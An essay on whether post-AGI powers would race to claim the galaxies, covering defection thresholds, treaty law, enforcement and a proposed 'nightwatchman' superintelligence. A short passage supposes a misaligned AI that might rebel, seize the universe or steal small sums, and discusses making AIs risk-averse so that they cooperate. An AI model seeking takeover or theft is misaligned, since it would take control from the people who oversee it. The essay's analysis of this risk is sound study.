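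Owners who fear losing their resources might also use them too early. Sandberg argues that most of the value of the universe's resources lies in using them in the very distant future, and that doing so too soon could reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰. The main reason is that computing takes less energy when the surroundings are colder, and the universe is cooling. An owner who expected to lose a star would use it at once instead of saving it for a trillion years. If the estimate is even roughly right, a peace that nobody trusts could waste far more than the race that came before it.

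### Can the settlers agree to slow down?

In the 2008 essay, Hanson argues that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate. At one extreme, Hanson imagines a stable central government that keeps every colonist's character the same for a million years, with each colonist working to stop its neighbours and descendants from changing. Those colonists would spread slowly if they wanted to. At the other extreme, colonists vary, nobody can restrain them, and the fastest come to dominate through evolution. Hanson expects life at the frontier would then be hard, with almost nothing left over for luxuries.

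The government would have to be strongest during what Hanson calls the "crucial era", which begins when competitive settlement of the stars first becomes possible. While the region around Earth is still growing or inventing quickly, it can send better-equipped and more advanced ships after anyone who breaks away, just as a late probe can overtake an early one. As growth and invention slow, the region loses its power to punish. Once enough settlers of different kinds are far enough away and moving fast enough, no threat or reward from home can reach them in time.

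So if a world order keeps the peace on Earth for a few decades after AGI and then lets settlers go where they like, it only postpones the problem until it can no longer solve it. Any restraints would have to travel with the settlers, which is why some proposals put a nightwatchman on each probe. Sandberg reaches a similar view, despite finding that travelling fast takes few resources. Settlers out of contact with one another can't agree on rules, so if they left with bad rules or none, the waste could still be enormous.

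Cooperation short of a universal government might also reduce the waste. Hanson expects that an intense race could favour groups of related colonies that cooperate along a single path through space, keep outsiders away and avoid sending two seeds to the same oasis. Such groups would lose resources to crowding only at their borders. But they would cooperate in order to race better, and they would still compete with other groups at the front.

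Hanson put at least a 5 per cent chance on the essay's assumptions, taken together, applying well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants a million years from now. That is fairly bold for so specific a forecast, but it still allows a high probability of other outcomes.

### Who controls what is left?

A race can consume very little of what it is run for and still leave the loser with nothing. In Sandberg's simplest contest, the richer group takes every star and might burn only a billionth of what it wins.

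A race can also waste a great deal and leave the balance of power unchanged. In the contest for the second galaxy, A and B burned a quarter of all the resources and finished as equal as they began. A treaty ending such a race would make both richer without changing that balance. A race that wastes little could therefore destroy a settled order that could survive a very wasteful one.

The fastest settlers may not end up in control, either. Hanson points out in the 2008 essay that the first colonists to stay at an oasis could hold it indefinitely, if defence takes as few resources as the essay assumes. A region would then belong to the descendants of the colonists who stayed, long after the front had passed.

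Suppose that group A makes up 90 per cent of the settlers at the front but leaves a permanent colony at only one oasis in a thousand, while group B makes up 10 per cent and leaves one at every twentieth. For every 10,000 oases that the front passes, A leaves 9 permanent colonies and B leaves 50. If the colonies then spread at the same rate into the deserted systems around them, B ends up with about 85 per cent of the region. B must still stay near the front, because it can leave colonies only in places it reaches. But leaving colonies takes few resources, so a slightly slower power that does so could end up with more than a faster one that uses up the resources it passes.

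Almost all the resources that anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, as MacAskill points out for Forethought, and how countries, companies or individuals divide them could shape the future for a very long time. The first division would be hard to reverse, and if claims hold, it would be more or less permanent.

An agreement is also worth more when a race would waste more. If racing would burn half of all the resources, two equal powers would each finish with a quarter of the total, and a treaty to share equally would double that. If racing would burn only 1 per cent, the treaty would raise each side's share from 49.5 to 50 per cent of the total, so equal powers would have little reason to bargain over waste. A weaker power would still want a treaty badly, because it stands to lose its whole share, but a stronger one might see no reason to sign.

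## Who would gain from breaking the peace?

A power that has agreed to share the galaxies has a reason to break its word if it expects to do better by trying to take them all. Suppose it gives itself a chance *p* of succeeding. Let *W* be the value it places on winning everything, *L* the value of what it would keep if it failed, and *S* the value of its agreed share. Defection pays if

*pW* + (1 − *p*)*L* > *S*

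which means that *p* must be greater than (*S* − *L*)/(*W* − *L*).

By Ord's count, 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Suppose two powers have agreed to take half each, and one of them values galaxies in proportion to their number and would have none left if it defected and failed. For this power, *W* is 20 billion, *L* is zero and *S* is 10 billion, so it gains by defecting if its chance of success is above 50 per cent.

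Now suppose that a power values every tenfold increase equally, so that going from one galaxy to ten is worth as much to it as going from one billion to ten billion. The value of its holdings is then the base-10 logarithm of the number of galaxies. On this scale all 20 billion galaxies are worth 10.3, half of them are worth 10, and a single galaxy is worth 0. A power that already holds half would gain 0.3 if defection succeeded and lose 10 if failure left it with one galaxy, so defection is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 10/10.3, or about 97 per cent. Such a power would prefer a certain 150,000 galaxies, less than a hundred-thousandth of the total, to an even chance of having all of them or just one.

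Both thresholds depend on what happens to a defector who fails. If it kept a billion galaxies, the thresholds would fall to 47 per cent for the proportional power and 77 per cent for the logarithmic one. If it went back to its agreed share, any chance of success would be enough to make defecting worthwhile for either power.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies the same logic to the United States and China. The winner takes 10,000 units of resources, the loser keeps one, and both sides value resources logarithmically. Each side prefers an even split unless its chance of winning exceeds 92.5 per cent. The threshold is higher if the prize is 20 billion galaxies, because a power that values resources logarithmically has more to lose when the prize is larger. For a power that values resources in proportion to their quantity, the threshold stays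 at 50 per cent however large the prize.

An agreement made when rivals have even odds of winning also has to hold if those odds change. A power whose utility grows with the logarithm of its resources, and which became 99 per cent sure of winning 20 billion galaxies, would accept no less than about 79 per cent of them. Forethought concludes that rivals should make a deal early, while neither knows who will lead.

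### Whose wants have a limit?

Most people probably resemble the logarithmic power more than the proportional one. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, point out that most people would rather be sure of power over their own life than take a 10 per cent chance of power over ten lives. They call a value resource-satiable if a limited amount of resources can more or less fulfil it. They estimate that the world economy would have to double only about six times before 5 per cent of its output could give everyone $40,000 a year. Earth probably has room for that much growth, so people with resource-satiable values would have little need for the Sun's whole output, let alone another galaxy.

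States are harder to classify. Forethought assumes that the United States and China value resources logarithmically but offers no evidence for this. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists limited appetite for resources among the reasons a human group with a decisive lead might not use it to take over the world. A commenter on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book, applied this point to the years when only the United States had nuclear weapons. The commenter thought the country would have refused a gamble with equal chances of ruling the world and being destroyed, but that an AI indifferent to risk might have accepted it.

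That history is weak evidence that wants were limited, because the odds of success may also have been poor. Another commenter doubted that losing a few cities would have crippled the Soviet Union, which had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

Some people value resources almost without limit. Total utilitarians, who hold that twice as many equally happy lives are twice as good, would want every galaxy they could fill with happy lives. Selfish wants can be unlimited too. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the examples of someone who wants ever more blissful copies of themselves and someone who values collecting galaxies for its own sake.

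A misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, might also have unlimited wants. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI that values paperclips in proportion to their number and has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. To get its cooperation, people would have to offer it more than half of the universe, as in the example of the galaxies.

Forethought suggests training AIs so that the more resources they have, the less they value any extra. In one of its examples, the value the AI places on money levels off so quickly that it would rather have a 51 per cent chance of about $394 than a 50 per cent chance of the universe. It would cooperate as long as it thought it was more likely to be paid than to rebel successfully.

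Some misaligned AIs may have modest wants without special training. According to *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, an AI that cares mainly about receiving its reward could be satisfied with few resources. Nobody knows whether such wants would stay modest as AIs became more capable. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader of *Risk-Averse AIs* said it would be surprising if anything like current training methods made a superintelligence reliably risk-averse. The reply was that success was likely enough to be worth pursuing, and more likely with the AIs that come before superintelligence.

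### Does abundance bring peace?

Once everyone is rich, powers that value resources logarithmically will be less willing to risk their fortunes for more, because the chance of success they need before defecting rises with the size of the prize. But wealth does not restrain anyone whose wants are unlimited, and abundance may reveal unlimited wants that nobody had noticed.

Suppose a ruler values galaxies at the base-10 logarithm of their number plus a billionth of a point per galaxy. At a thousand galaxies, the logarithm contributes 3 points and the extra term a millionth of a point, too little to detect from the ruler's behaviour. At ten billion galaxies, both terms contribute 10 points. The ruler's threshold for defection is then about 66 per cent, instead of the 97 per cent that the logarithm alone would give. How people spend money today is therefore weak evidence of how they would behave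 if galaxies were at stake.

Great wealth doesn't seem to make people much more generous. Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6 per cent of what their wealth would earn at a 5 per cent return. This is only weak evidence about people millions of times richer, but it doesn't suggest that the rich run out of things to want for themselves.

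Longer lives could also make more people care about distant galaxies. A galaxy that takes a billion years to reach is of no personal use to someone who expects to die at 90, but it might be to someone who expects to live indefinitely. Bostrom and colleagues add that more people might care about the far future in a more stable society, because they could expect today's decisions to last. A settled order could therefore make distant resources more valuable to people, which would give them more reason to overturn it.

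Abundance cannot satisfy a desire to be ahead of others, because doubling everyone's holdings leaves their ranks unchanged. A ruler who values coming first at 1, a tie at 0 and coming second at −1 gains on average by defecting from a tie if their chance of coming first is above 50 per cent. A ruler who dreads coming second three times as much as they enjoy coming first needs a chance above 75 per cent. Competitive rulers are therefore not always reckless, but a larger prize does not make them more peaceful.

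Even a few actors with unlimited wants could endanger the peace, since a race like Hanson's would favour expanders whatever most people wanted.

### Fear of being second

As in the stag hunt, a power content with its share might still launch if it expects its rival to launch. Suppose the rivals value galaxies logarithmically, the loser keeps one galaxy, and each side has an even chance of winning if both launch. If only one side launches, its chance of winning depends on the size of the first-mover advantage. If neither launches, they keep the even split.

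| Chance of winning for a side that launches alone | A power launches if it thinks the chance that its rival will launch is above |
|---|---|
| 60% | 79% |
| 75% | 47% |
| 90% | 15% |

When the first-mover advantage is large, a 15 per cent chance that its rival will launch is enough to make a contented power launch. Its rival can make the same calculation, so each has reason to worry that the other will launch out of suspicion. A proportional power would launch in every row of the table, even if it were certain that its rival would not.

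In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when a bargain could spare both sides the losses of war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies his argument to superintelligence. One reason it gives is that each side hides its strength and may misjudge its rival's. Suppose two proportional powers each believe they have a 60 per cent chance of winning. If fighting would waste nothing, each will demand 60 per cent of the galaxies, and no division can satisfy both. If it would waste at least a sixth of the prize, each would settle for half. But a race that used as few resources as Sandberg's would waste almost nothing, leaving very little room for a bargain.

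The other reason is that neither side can bind itself to keep a promise. The essay gives a country that develops superintelligence alone a more than 50 per cent chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Its rivals would much rather receive a share of the new wealth than risk nuclear war, but nobody could force the country to share once it had that advantage, so they might attack before then. A promise to divide the galaxies could not be enforced either.

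Distrust lowers the chance of success a power needs to justify trying to take everything, even if it has no wish to rule. Suppose a power values galaxies on a base-10 logarithmic scale, gives the agreement a 60 per cent chance of holding, and expects to keep one galaxy if it collapses. Its promised 10 billion galaxies are then worth 6 to it instead of 10, and it gains by trying to take everything if its chance of success is above 58 per cent. A secret launch that was certain to secure two million galaxies would also be better than trusting the agreement. The power might regard the launch as insurance, since two million is only a ten-thousandth of the total, but its rival would see it as a betrayal.

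Forethought finds a similar problem with AIs that are too averse to risk. Such an AI might steal a near-certain $10 rather than cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394. Actors with limited wants are therefore less likely to try to seize everything, but they can be more tempted by small, safe violations.

Dividing space resources can also cause distrust, because whoever holds them can use them to get more. Powell (2006) argues that the same commitment problem lies behind preventive wars, first strikes and disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. A power that gave up Mercury would have to bargain over everything else with a stronger rival, so it might refuse a fair division today because it could not count on a fair one later.

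### What is a galaxy worth now?

If almost nobody wants distant galaxies, those who do might be able to buy them. Thomas Kwa, an AI researcher, guessed in 2026 that if galaxies were auctioned, an average one would sell for the equivalent of $250 to $25,000 invested in the stock market today. The upper figure is based on the assumption that 20 billion galaxies would together be worth as much as all the world's assets, about $500 trillion. At the lower figure, they would be worth 1 per cent of that, and 10 billion of them would cost $2.5 trillion.

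Kwa based the lower figure on politics, not on what buyers would pay. Kwa expects that if galaxies sold for less, whoever held power a thousand years later would declare the auction unfair, then cancel the sales or shoot down the owners' probes. Sales have come to look unfair before. Forethought notes that in the 1990s most Russians sold their vouchers for shares in the nation's wealth for trivial sums, which left a small group of insiders extremely rich. Proposals for tradable shares in galaxies raise a similar worry.

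Kwa held the estimate weakly. It assumes that people can invest in assets that keep pace with the economy until the auction, and readers doubted that today's fortunes would keep their share of wealth after such large changes. Nobody sells galaxies now, so there is no market price to check the estimate against.

Even a real market price for distant galaxies would be hard to interpret. A low price could mean that people do not care about owning them, in which case a buyer with unlimited wants could satisfy them without fighting. It could also mean that people care but doubt that anyone will respect their ownership for a billion years. A buyer who shared that doubt would still have a reason to reach the galaxies first.

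### Trading instead of seizing

An even split is a poor bargain between a power whose wants grow logarithmically with resources and one whose wants grow in proportion to them. The logarithmic power values 10 billion galaxies only slightly more than 5 billion, while the proportional power has more to gain from breaking the agreement. The table shows how each side's threshold for breaking it changes as the proportional power's share grows, if a failed defector keeps one galaxy.

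| Logarithmic power's share | Proportional power's share | Logarithmic power defects above | Proportional power defects above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 10 billion | 97% | 50% |
| 5 billion | 15 billion | 94% | 75% |
| 2 billion | 18 billion | 90% | 90% |
| 0.2 billion | 19.8 billion | 81% | 99% |

If the proportional power gets nine-tenths of the galaxies, neither side gains by defecting unless it is at least 90 per cent sure of winning. The logarithmic power would want something in return for giving up so much, such as more of the solar system or more goods soon. Tomasik (2013) argues more generally, in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, that rivals with different values can expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything.

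The trade would fail if the extra galaxies made the proportional power strong enough to take the rest. Distance reduces that danger, since nobody could use a galaxy a billion light years away against Earth for at least a billion years. *Stratified Utopia* describes giving ordinary values the resources near Earth and unusual values the distant galaxies. Forethought imagines people with common-sense values keeping the Milky Way while total utilitarians settle every other reachable galaxy. Both groups would then get nearly everything they wanted. The utilitarians would still need a lot of energy near the Sun to launch their probes, and their neighbours would have to trust them with it.

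Such a division also requires that the people who keep the Milky Way want nothing more. A power whose utility grows with the logarithm of its resources would always want more, so it would still have a great deal to gain if it held only the Milky Way. If it would lose nothing by failing, it would break the peace even if its chance of success were tiny.

Trade is hardest when both sides have unlimited wants, because neither has galaxies to spare. Forethought adds that similar values can also make trade harder. For example, two groups that both want to fill the universe with worship, but of different gods, may have less to trade with each other than with an environmentalist.

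They could still gain by pooling resources for something they both value. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives an example in which people value copies of themselves a thousand times as much as a good that everyone shares. If they all contribute to the shared good, each gets a million times as much of it as they could provide alone, so each is a thousand times better off. Two powers would gain far less, but perhaps enough to keep the peace. If both valued a joint project 80 per cent as much as their own plans, putting all 20 billion galaxies into it would be worth as much to each as 16 billion galaxies of its own. A proportional power that would be left with nothing if it failed would then defect only if its chance of success were above 80 per cent.

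Differences in values make trade possible, but they also make threats possible. Someone who cares nothing about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless a rival who does care gives up its galaxies. If the threat works, the rival loses resources and gains nothing, and if it fails, the animals may suffer. Forethought is not sure that all sides would accept a legal system able to prevent such threats, or that such a system would last.

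## Could a rule against racing be agreed and enforced?

The countries most able to start a race for space have already agreed on some rules in the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. It has 115 parties (Haqq-Misra, 2023, *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*), including the United States, Russia and China. Under Article II, no state may make any part of space its own territory, whether by declaring sovereignty over it, using it or occupying it.

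The treaty does not settle who owns what a miner digs up. In 2015 the United States passed the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act, which lets US citizens own and sell the resources they extract from asteroids and other bodies, but disclaims US sovereignty over the bodies. The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States and seven partners signed in 2020, also state that extraction does not inherently count as national appropriation. Haqq-Misra adds that Luxembourg, Japan and the United Arab Emirates also authorise mining.

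### How much of a Dyson swarm would be legal?

Suppose a company wanted to take Mercury apart and turn it into solar collectors. Its government would have to authorise the project and keep supervising it, because Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do in space. Neither the company nor its government could claim Mercury, but the company could mine the planet until nothing was left, and under a law like the American one it would own the ore. Article VIII protects the ownership of objects that people build on a celestial body, so the company would probably own the collectors too, and it wouldn't need to own the Sun to absorb its light.

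A rival government could argue that consuming a whole planet is appropriation "by means of use", which Article II forbids. No court has ruled on a comparable case. The rival could also ask for consultations under Article IX if it expected harmful interference with its own activities, but it would have no veto.

Inspection has a similar gap. Article XII opens installations on the Moon and other celestial bodies to visitors from other states, on reasonable notice and if the visits are reciprocal. Inspectors could visit factories on Mercury, but they would have no right to visit collectors orbiting the Sun. Haqq-Misra suggests that visits might extend to orbiting space stations, but the wording does not support this. Article X requires states only to consider requests to observe their launches. Article IV bans military bases only on celestial bodies, though it bans nuclear weapons and other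 weapons of mass destruction throughout space. A swarm that beams power to factories would not obviously count as a weapon unless its owner aimed the beam at someone.

Any party may leave the treaty a year after giving notice. A party whose factories doubled every month could multiply them about 4,000-fold in that year, before its obligations ended.

In January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, for permission to put up to a million data-centre satellites into orbit around Earth. SpaceX called them the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use the full power of its star, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The FCC approved the plan on 25 November, as Neenan (2026) reported in *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch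 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*.

It would be a very small first step. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) gives the satellites' size as 70 to 75 metres. Even if each were a 75-metre square in constant sunlight, a million of them would intercept less than 8 trillion watts, which is under half of what humanity uses and about one part in 50 trillion of the Sun's output.

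When the FCC licensed SpaceX's orbital data centre constellation, it set deployment deadlines that SpaceX had asked it to waive. The first satellite must be in orbit by November 2033, half of them by 2038 and all of them by 2040. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* lists spectrum restrictions and safeguards against interference among the other conditions. Deployment deadlines stop companies from hoarding permissions, but they also penalise waiting, which a rule against racing would have to reward.

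### Would governments accept a stronger rule?

Any party can propose an amendment to the treaty, and it takes effect once a majority (58 of the 115 parties) accepts it. But an amendment binds only the states that accept it, so if 114 adopted a limit on expansion, the last would still be free to ignore it.

Haqq-Misra expects the space powers to oppose any new body with authority over them, reject compulsory sharing of resources, and stay out of new space treaties. The Moon Agreement of 1979 declared the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and called for states to share the benefits. Haqq-Misra counts seventeen parties to it, none of which can launch spacecraft. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela have stayed out of the Law of the Sea Convention, partly because it gives an international authority control over deep-seabed mining.

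Haqq-Misra offers these expectations as a working hypothesis that could be wrong, and they apply less clearly to an agreement to wait. Such an agreement would not redistribute anything between states, and it might not need a new authority. The Antarctic Treaty is a closer precedent. The states active in Antarctica negotiated it outside the United Nations and kept their sovereignty. The few states able to send a self-replicating probe could begin a pact on launches in the same way. But no state could have come to dominate the rest by mining Antarctica, so the treaty's members have never been as tempted to break it as the parties to a launch pact would be.

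A ban on leaving the solar system would also conflict with Article I of the Outer Space Treaty, which leaves space free for all states to explore and use. States could give up that freedom by agreement, but they would have no clear right to take it from a country that refused to sign. Haqq-Misra considers a company that launches from one of the few countries outside the Outer Space Treaty. The company's home state would still be responsible for supervising it, and both states could be liable for damage to others. But settling an empty star system does not count as damage under liability law, even if rivals wanted the system for themselves.

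Even if governments sign no agreement, law may still develop from practice. Haqq-Misra points out that much of maritime law began when states recognised what sailors were already doing. In a race for space, law that developed this way would follow the practices of whoever got there first.

### Watching for launches

A pact against racing would be easiest to police while everyone still lived in one solar system, because news of a launch would reach every rival within hours.

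A launch would be easier to hide if the probe were slower, because it would take less energy. Armstrong and Sandberg's fission probe, with its 30-gram replicator, weighs 35 tonnes at launch and travels at half the speed of light. Its kinetic energy equals about eleven months of humanity's present energy use, and nobody on Earth today could divert that much unnoticed. At a tenth of light speed, the same replicator needs far less braking fuel, and by their rocket formula the probe would weigh about 370 grams. Launching it would take 46 gigawatt-hours, which a large power station produces in two days. It would reach Alpha Centauri in about 43 years.

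The launcher would be harder to hide than the power supply. An electromagnetic gun that accelerated the probe at a million times Earth's gravity would have to be 45,000 kilometres long, more than the distance around the Earth. Inspection would also be easier if replicators cannot be made so small. With a replicator as heavy as Hein's 260 tonnes of computers and equipment, even the slow launch would take as much energy as humanity uses in nearly three years.

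Forethought acknowledges that nobody knows the smallest probe worth worrying about. A pact could allow probes that are very slow or cannot copy themselves, since they would threaten nobody. The rule has to cover the first probe that could win a race if its owners chose to start one.

Forethought argues that delaying departures would give people time to reflect on the rules that settlers should take with them, and scientists time to learn which dangers those rules must cover. Ord estimates that waiting a century would shrink the volume within reach by about one part in 50 million. But the pact might not last that long. If there were a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody broke it, it would have a 60 per cent chance of lasting fifty years and a 37 per cent chance of lasting a hundred.

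Waiting until the technology matures also makes the end of the wait more dangerous, because probes launched later can no longer overtake earlier ones. A pact that expired at that point would set off the race it was meant to prevent, so its members would need to agree in advance who launches what, and when.

### Punishment at a distance

After the probes leave, enforcement gets much slower. A message to the nearest star and its reply take more than eight years, and an exchange with the Andromeda galaxy takes about five million. Kevin Kohler, whom Forethought cites, points out that historical empires held together with delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. In three months, light travels about 16,000 times the distance between Earth and the Sun, which is far beyond Neptune but only a seventeenth of the way to Alpha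 Centauri.

Britain's American colonies broke away although the crossing took only a month or two, so three months was not a safe limit even then. An interstellar ruler would have a further handicap. Ships from England carried orders and soldiers at the same speed, but a message to Alpha Centauri would travel at the speed of light and the force to back it up would follow more slowly.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how long punishment can be delayed before the threat of it stops deterring defection. When punishment came in the next round, restraint was worthwhile if *d*, the weight a power gives to that round, was at least one half. If a round lasts a year and punishment arrives *k* years after a defection, the defector enjoys the gains for *k* years instead of one, so restraint is worthwhile only if *d*ᵏ is at least one half. The table assumes that news of the defection travels to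 Earth at the speed of light and that a punishing force returns at half that speed.

| Defector's distance from Earth | Punishment arrives after | Threat works if the defector discounts each year by less than |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha Centauri, 4.25 light years | 13 years | 5% |
| 100 light years | 300 years | 0.2% |
| 100,000 light years | 300,000 years | 0.0002% |
| Andromeda, 2.5 million light years | 7.5 million years | 0.00001% |

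The threat of punishment might deter an ordinary government as far away as Alpha Centauri, but not much farther. A very patient machine could in principle be deterred by punishment millions of years away, provided it expected the punishers still to exist, remember and care. The punishers might not act, though, because Forethought notes that punishing an aggressor would be difficult and use up resources, so those in each neighbouring galaxy would rather strengthen their own defences and leave the job to others. Punishment might also fail if defenders can hold a star system with far fewer resources than an attacker needs.

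Settlers might also leave to escape the law. In *Outrunning the law*, Armstrong and colleagues consider what happens when powerful groups pursue weaker ones or try to restrain them. They assume that settlers can turn any new resources into more factories and copy natural processes, including some mental ones. The likeliest choices are then to flee at a large fraction of light speed or to expand everywhere and claim as much as possible. They conclude that any reasonably large spacefaring group could do either fairly easily.

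If fugitives left at 99 per cent of light speed and their pursuers followed a year later at 99.9 per cent, the pursuers would need about 110 light years to catch up. At Sandberg's density there are more than 20,000 stars within that distance, and the pursuers would have to guess which one the fugitives were heading for. If the fugitives changed their sideways speed by one kilometre a second when they were a light year from their destination, they would arrive about 32 million kilometres from where their old course led.

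The faster a ship travels, the harder it is to see coming and the less it can dodge. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers a ship so fast that its clocks run 10,000 times slower than those of the galaxy around it. A signal sent from a light year away would arrive only 0.15 seconds before the ship, so anyone trying to intercept it would need to know its path in advance. But even accelerating at about Earth's gravity, the ship could move less than 50,000 kilometres sideways in a year of the galaxy's time, so an enemy who guessed its route could scatter material in the way. The paper concludes that such travellers would be under pressure to stay hidden.

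Armstrong and colleagues add that a group could expand everywhere first to prevent others from escaping, presumably by occupying the places where fugitives would have to stop. The enforcer would then be doing what a rule against racing forbids. Its rivals could hardly tell a police operation of that size from a conquest unless they took part on equal terms.

### Would scattered settlements fight?

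Distance would matter less if settlements out of one another's reach lived in peace anyway. *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation* (2015) asks whether interstellar political institutions are possible even in principle, and whether anarchy is inevitable if they are not.

The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that a settled galaxy would probably be violent. Settlers in different places would diverge in their bodies, minds and beliefs until they could no longer understand one another's intentions. They would have immensely powerful weapons, and no government could police them across interstellar distances. Torres also doubted that deterrence would keep the peace. Each settlement would then have reason to strike before a neighbour did, as in the war of all against all that Thomas Hobbes imagined in a world without a ruler. Torres concluded that humanity should delay settling space, or perhaps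 never do it.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney reached a similar conclusion in *Dark Skies* (2020), with more attention to the solar system. He argues that people who could move asteroids away from Earth could also move them towards it, and that colonies on other worlds would become rivals able to destroy their home planet. *Brightening the Skies* (Crawford, 2022) looks instead to institutions that could reduce the geopolitical risks of expansion.

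The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied to Torres in 2019 that this Hobbesian picture was largely flawed and unpersuasive. Ćirković agreed that strategists should take the risk of great suffering in space seriously, but he saw a greater danger that people would believe the sceptics and delay or prevent a flourishing future in space. By Ord's figures, a short delay would lose almost nothing, so this worry is strongest for a permanent delay.

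Torres's argument works only if striking first benefits the attacker. The case that claims to stars would hold rests largely on the difficulty of seizing resources, since attackers must slow down in full view and fight for them. But Torres's settlers want safety, and destroying a neighbour would be enough for them. A one-tonne projectile at 99 per cent of light speed carries as much energy as 130,000 one-megaton bombs. With perfect launchers, a complete Dyson swarm could supply enough energy to launch about 700,000 such projectiles every second. If the attackers launched from 4.25 light years away, their victims would have about 16 days of warning.

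A settlement on one planet might not survive such an attack. A swarm of millions of separate habitats, spread over an orbit and changing course at random, would be much harder to destroy. Sixteen days would also give its owners time to fire back, so two neighbouring swarms would have something like nuclear deterrence. Deterrence would fail, though, if the victims couldn't tell which of many neighbours had fired. Torres's fears therefore apply best to young settlements crowded onto planets, and Ćirković's confidence to old ones that have spread out. But a neighbour that expected to fear a settlement later would do best to attack while it was still young.

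### One rogue system

Settlements safe from invasion could still face a danger that no local defence would stop. Jordan Stone argues that a reckless or malicious group in one star system might be able to destroy all the others. Stone and Forethought both discuss the example of vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its most stable state, and a sufficiently violent experiment, perhaps needing the energy of a star, might tip it into a more stable one. Because the change would spread at the speed of light, it would destroy everything it reached without warning.

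Stone also worries about contagious ideas harmful enough to topple a civilisation, self-replicating weapons, and faster-than-light travel, if physics allows it. Stone guesses that at least half of the dangers on this scale are undiscovered.

A large number of settlements makes even tiny risks serious. Ord points out that 100 billion settled systems would together go through 100 billion centuries of this kind of risk every century. If each system had a one-in-a-trillion chance per century of causing a catastrophe that destroyed the galaxy, the chance of destruction would be 10 per cent per century and 63 per cent within a thousand years.

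The calculation fails if nobody can cause such a catastrophe. Stone's credence that these dangers are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation varies between 20 and 70 per cent. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 per cent chance that people with the most advanced technology possible could trigger vacuum decay on purpose. The calculation also assumes that the systems decide independently. If the same program ran every system, the whole galaxy would be either almost certainly safe or almost certainly doomed. Stone thinks one of the strongest reasons for optimism is that advanced civilisations may all conclude that they should not risk destroying everything.

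Stone argues that a catastrophe is likely if the actors in space are powerful, diverse and very numerous. Removing any one of these conditions would reduce the danger. For example, civilisation could stay in the solar system, or send out machines that gather energy without founding independent societies.

Stone also suggests capping what anyone may own below the amount needed to cause a catastrophe, and allowing only an enforcer to own more. The cap would also limit racing, because nobody could legally collect enough resources to outrun everyone else. But several owners could pool their holdings, so the enforcer would have to watch alliances as well as individuals. If the owners policed the cap themselves, a few who thought it foolish could join together and break it. A separate enforcer might become corrupt or cause the catastrophe itself.

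Forethought adds two harms that a rogue system could cause without destroying anyone. It could start a wasteful race or create suffering far beyond the scale of factory farming, and neighbours unable to invade it could not stop either. Forethought considers some such failures a statistical certainty because billions of galaxies would be drifting apart culturally. It concludes that rules must work inside each system and stop violations before they happen.

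### A nightwatchman on every probe

The AI Futures Project mentions one way to do this in its supplement on governing space, and Forethought developed it in August 2026. The proposal is named after the philosopher Robert Nozick's nightwatchman state, a government that only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its people. Here the nightwatchman is a superintelligence that enforces a short universal code in every settled system. Settlers must respect property rights, must not risk destroying the universe and must not create suffering on an astronomical scale, but may otherwise live as they like.

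The scheme works as follows:

1. Every probe that leaves the solar system carries a nightwatchman.
2. When the probe founds a colony, the nightwatchman keeps a decisive strategic advantage over everyone in it. It monitors the growth of industry and the creation of other superintelligences, each of which must either share its aims or be too weak to interfere.
3. It stops any probe from leaving the colony without a copy of the nightwatchman, and any probe that would break the limits on racing.
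4. It, or a delegate it trusts, checks how the colonists use computers and other resources, so that it can prevent forbidden projects.
5. It accepts changes to the code from legitimate authorities, such as a new prohibition that everyone has voted for.

Each new colony receives a copy of the enforcement system, so enforcement spreads as fast as settlement and doesn't depend on messages from Earth. The result is a singleton by Bostrom's definition, although no central ruler gives it orders. Two rival powers that wanted to preserve their balance on Earth would therefore have to create a system stronger than either of them everywhere beyond Earth.

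The nightwatchman could also make promises binding across great distances. Forethought imagines a trade between Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl agrees to spend resources on the pure pleasure that Andy values, and Andy agrees to run copies of Earl. From a distance, Earl couldn't easily tell whether Andy's computers were running the copies. If Andy cheated, Earl would find out more than two million years later, after keeping his side of the deal the whole time. With a nightwatchman at both ends, the two could write an enforceable contract. Nightwatchmen might also collect taxes for goods that many systems would share, such as defence against aliens.

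Forethought raises three objections to its own proposal. The first is lock-in, because nobody could later overthrow a bad code. A code that was too broad and hard to change might prevent moral progress, while rogue settlers would find ways around one that was too narrow or too easy to change. Forethought replies that people should decide on the final version only after long reflection, and that alternatives, such as having one wise AI make every important decision, might leave less freedom. It thinks the nightwatchman may involve close to the least lock-in that would avoid catastrophe.

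Updates to the law would ease the problem, but anyone who could forge an order from a legitimate authority could then rewrite the law in every system the order reached. Forethought expects few updates to be necessary, since people will probably know most of the physics before they leave. Distant colonies will eventually stop receiving messages from Earth as the universe expands.

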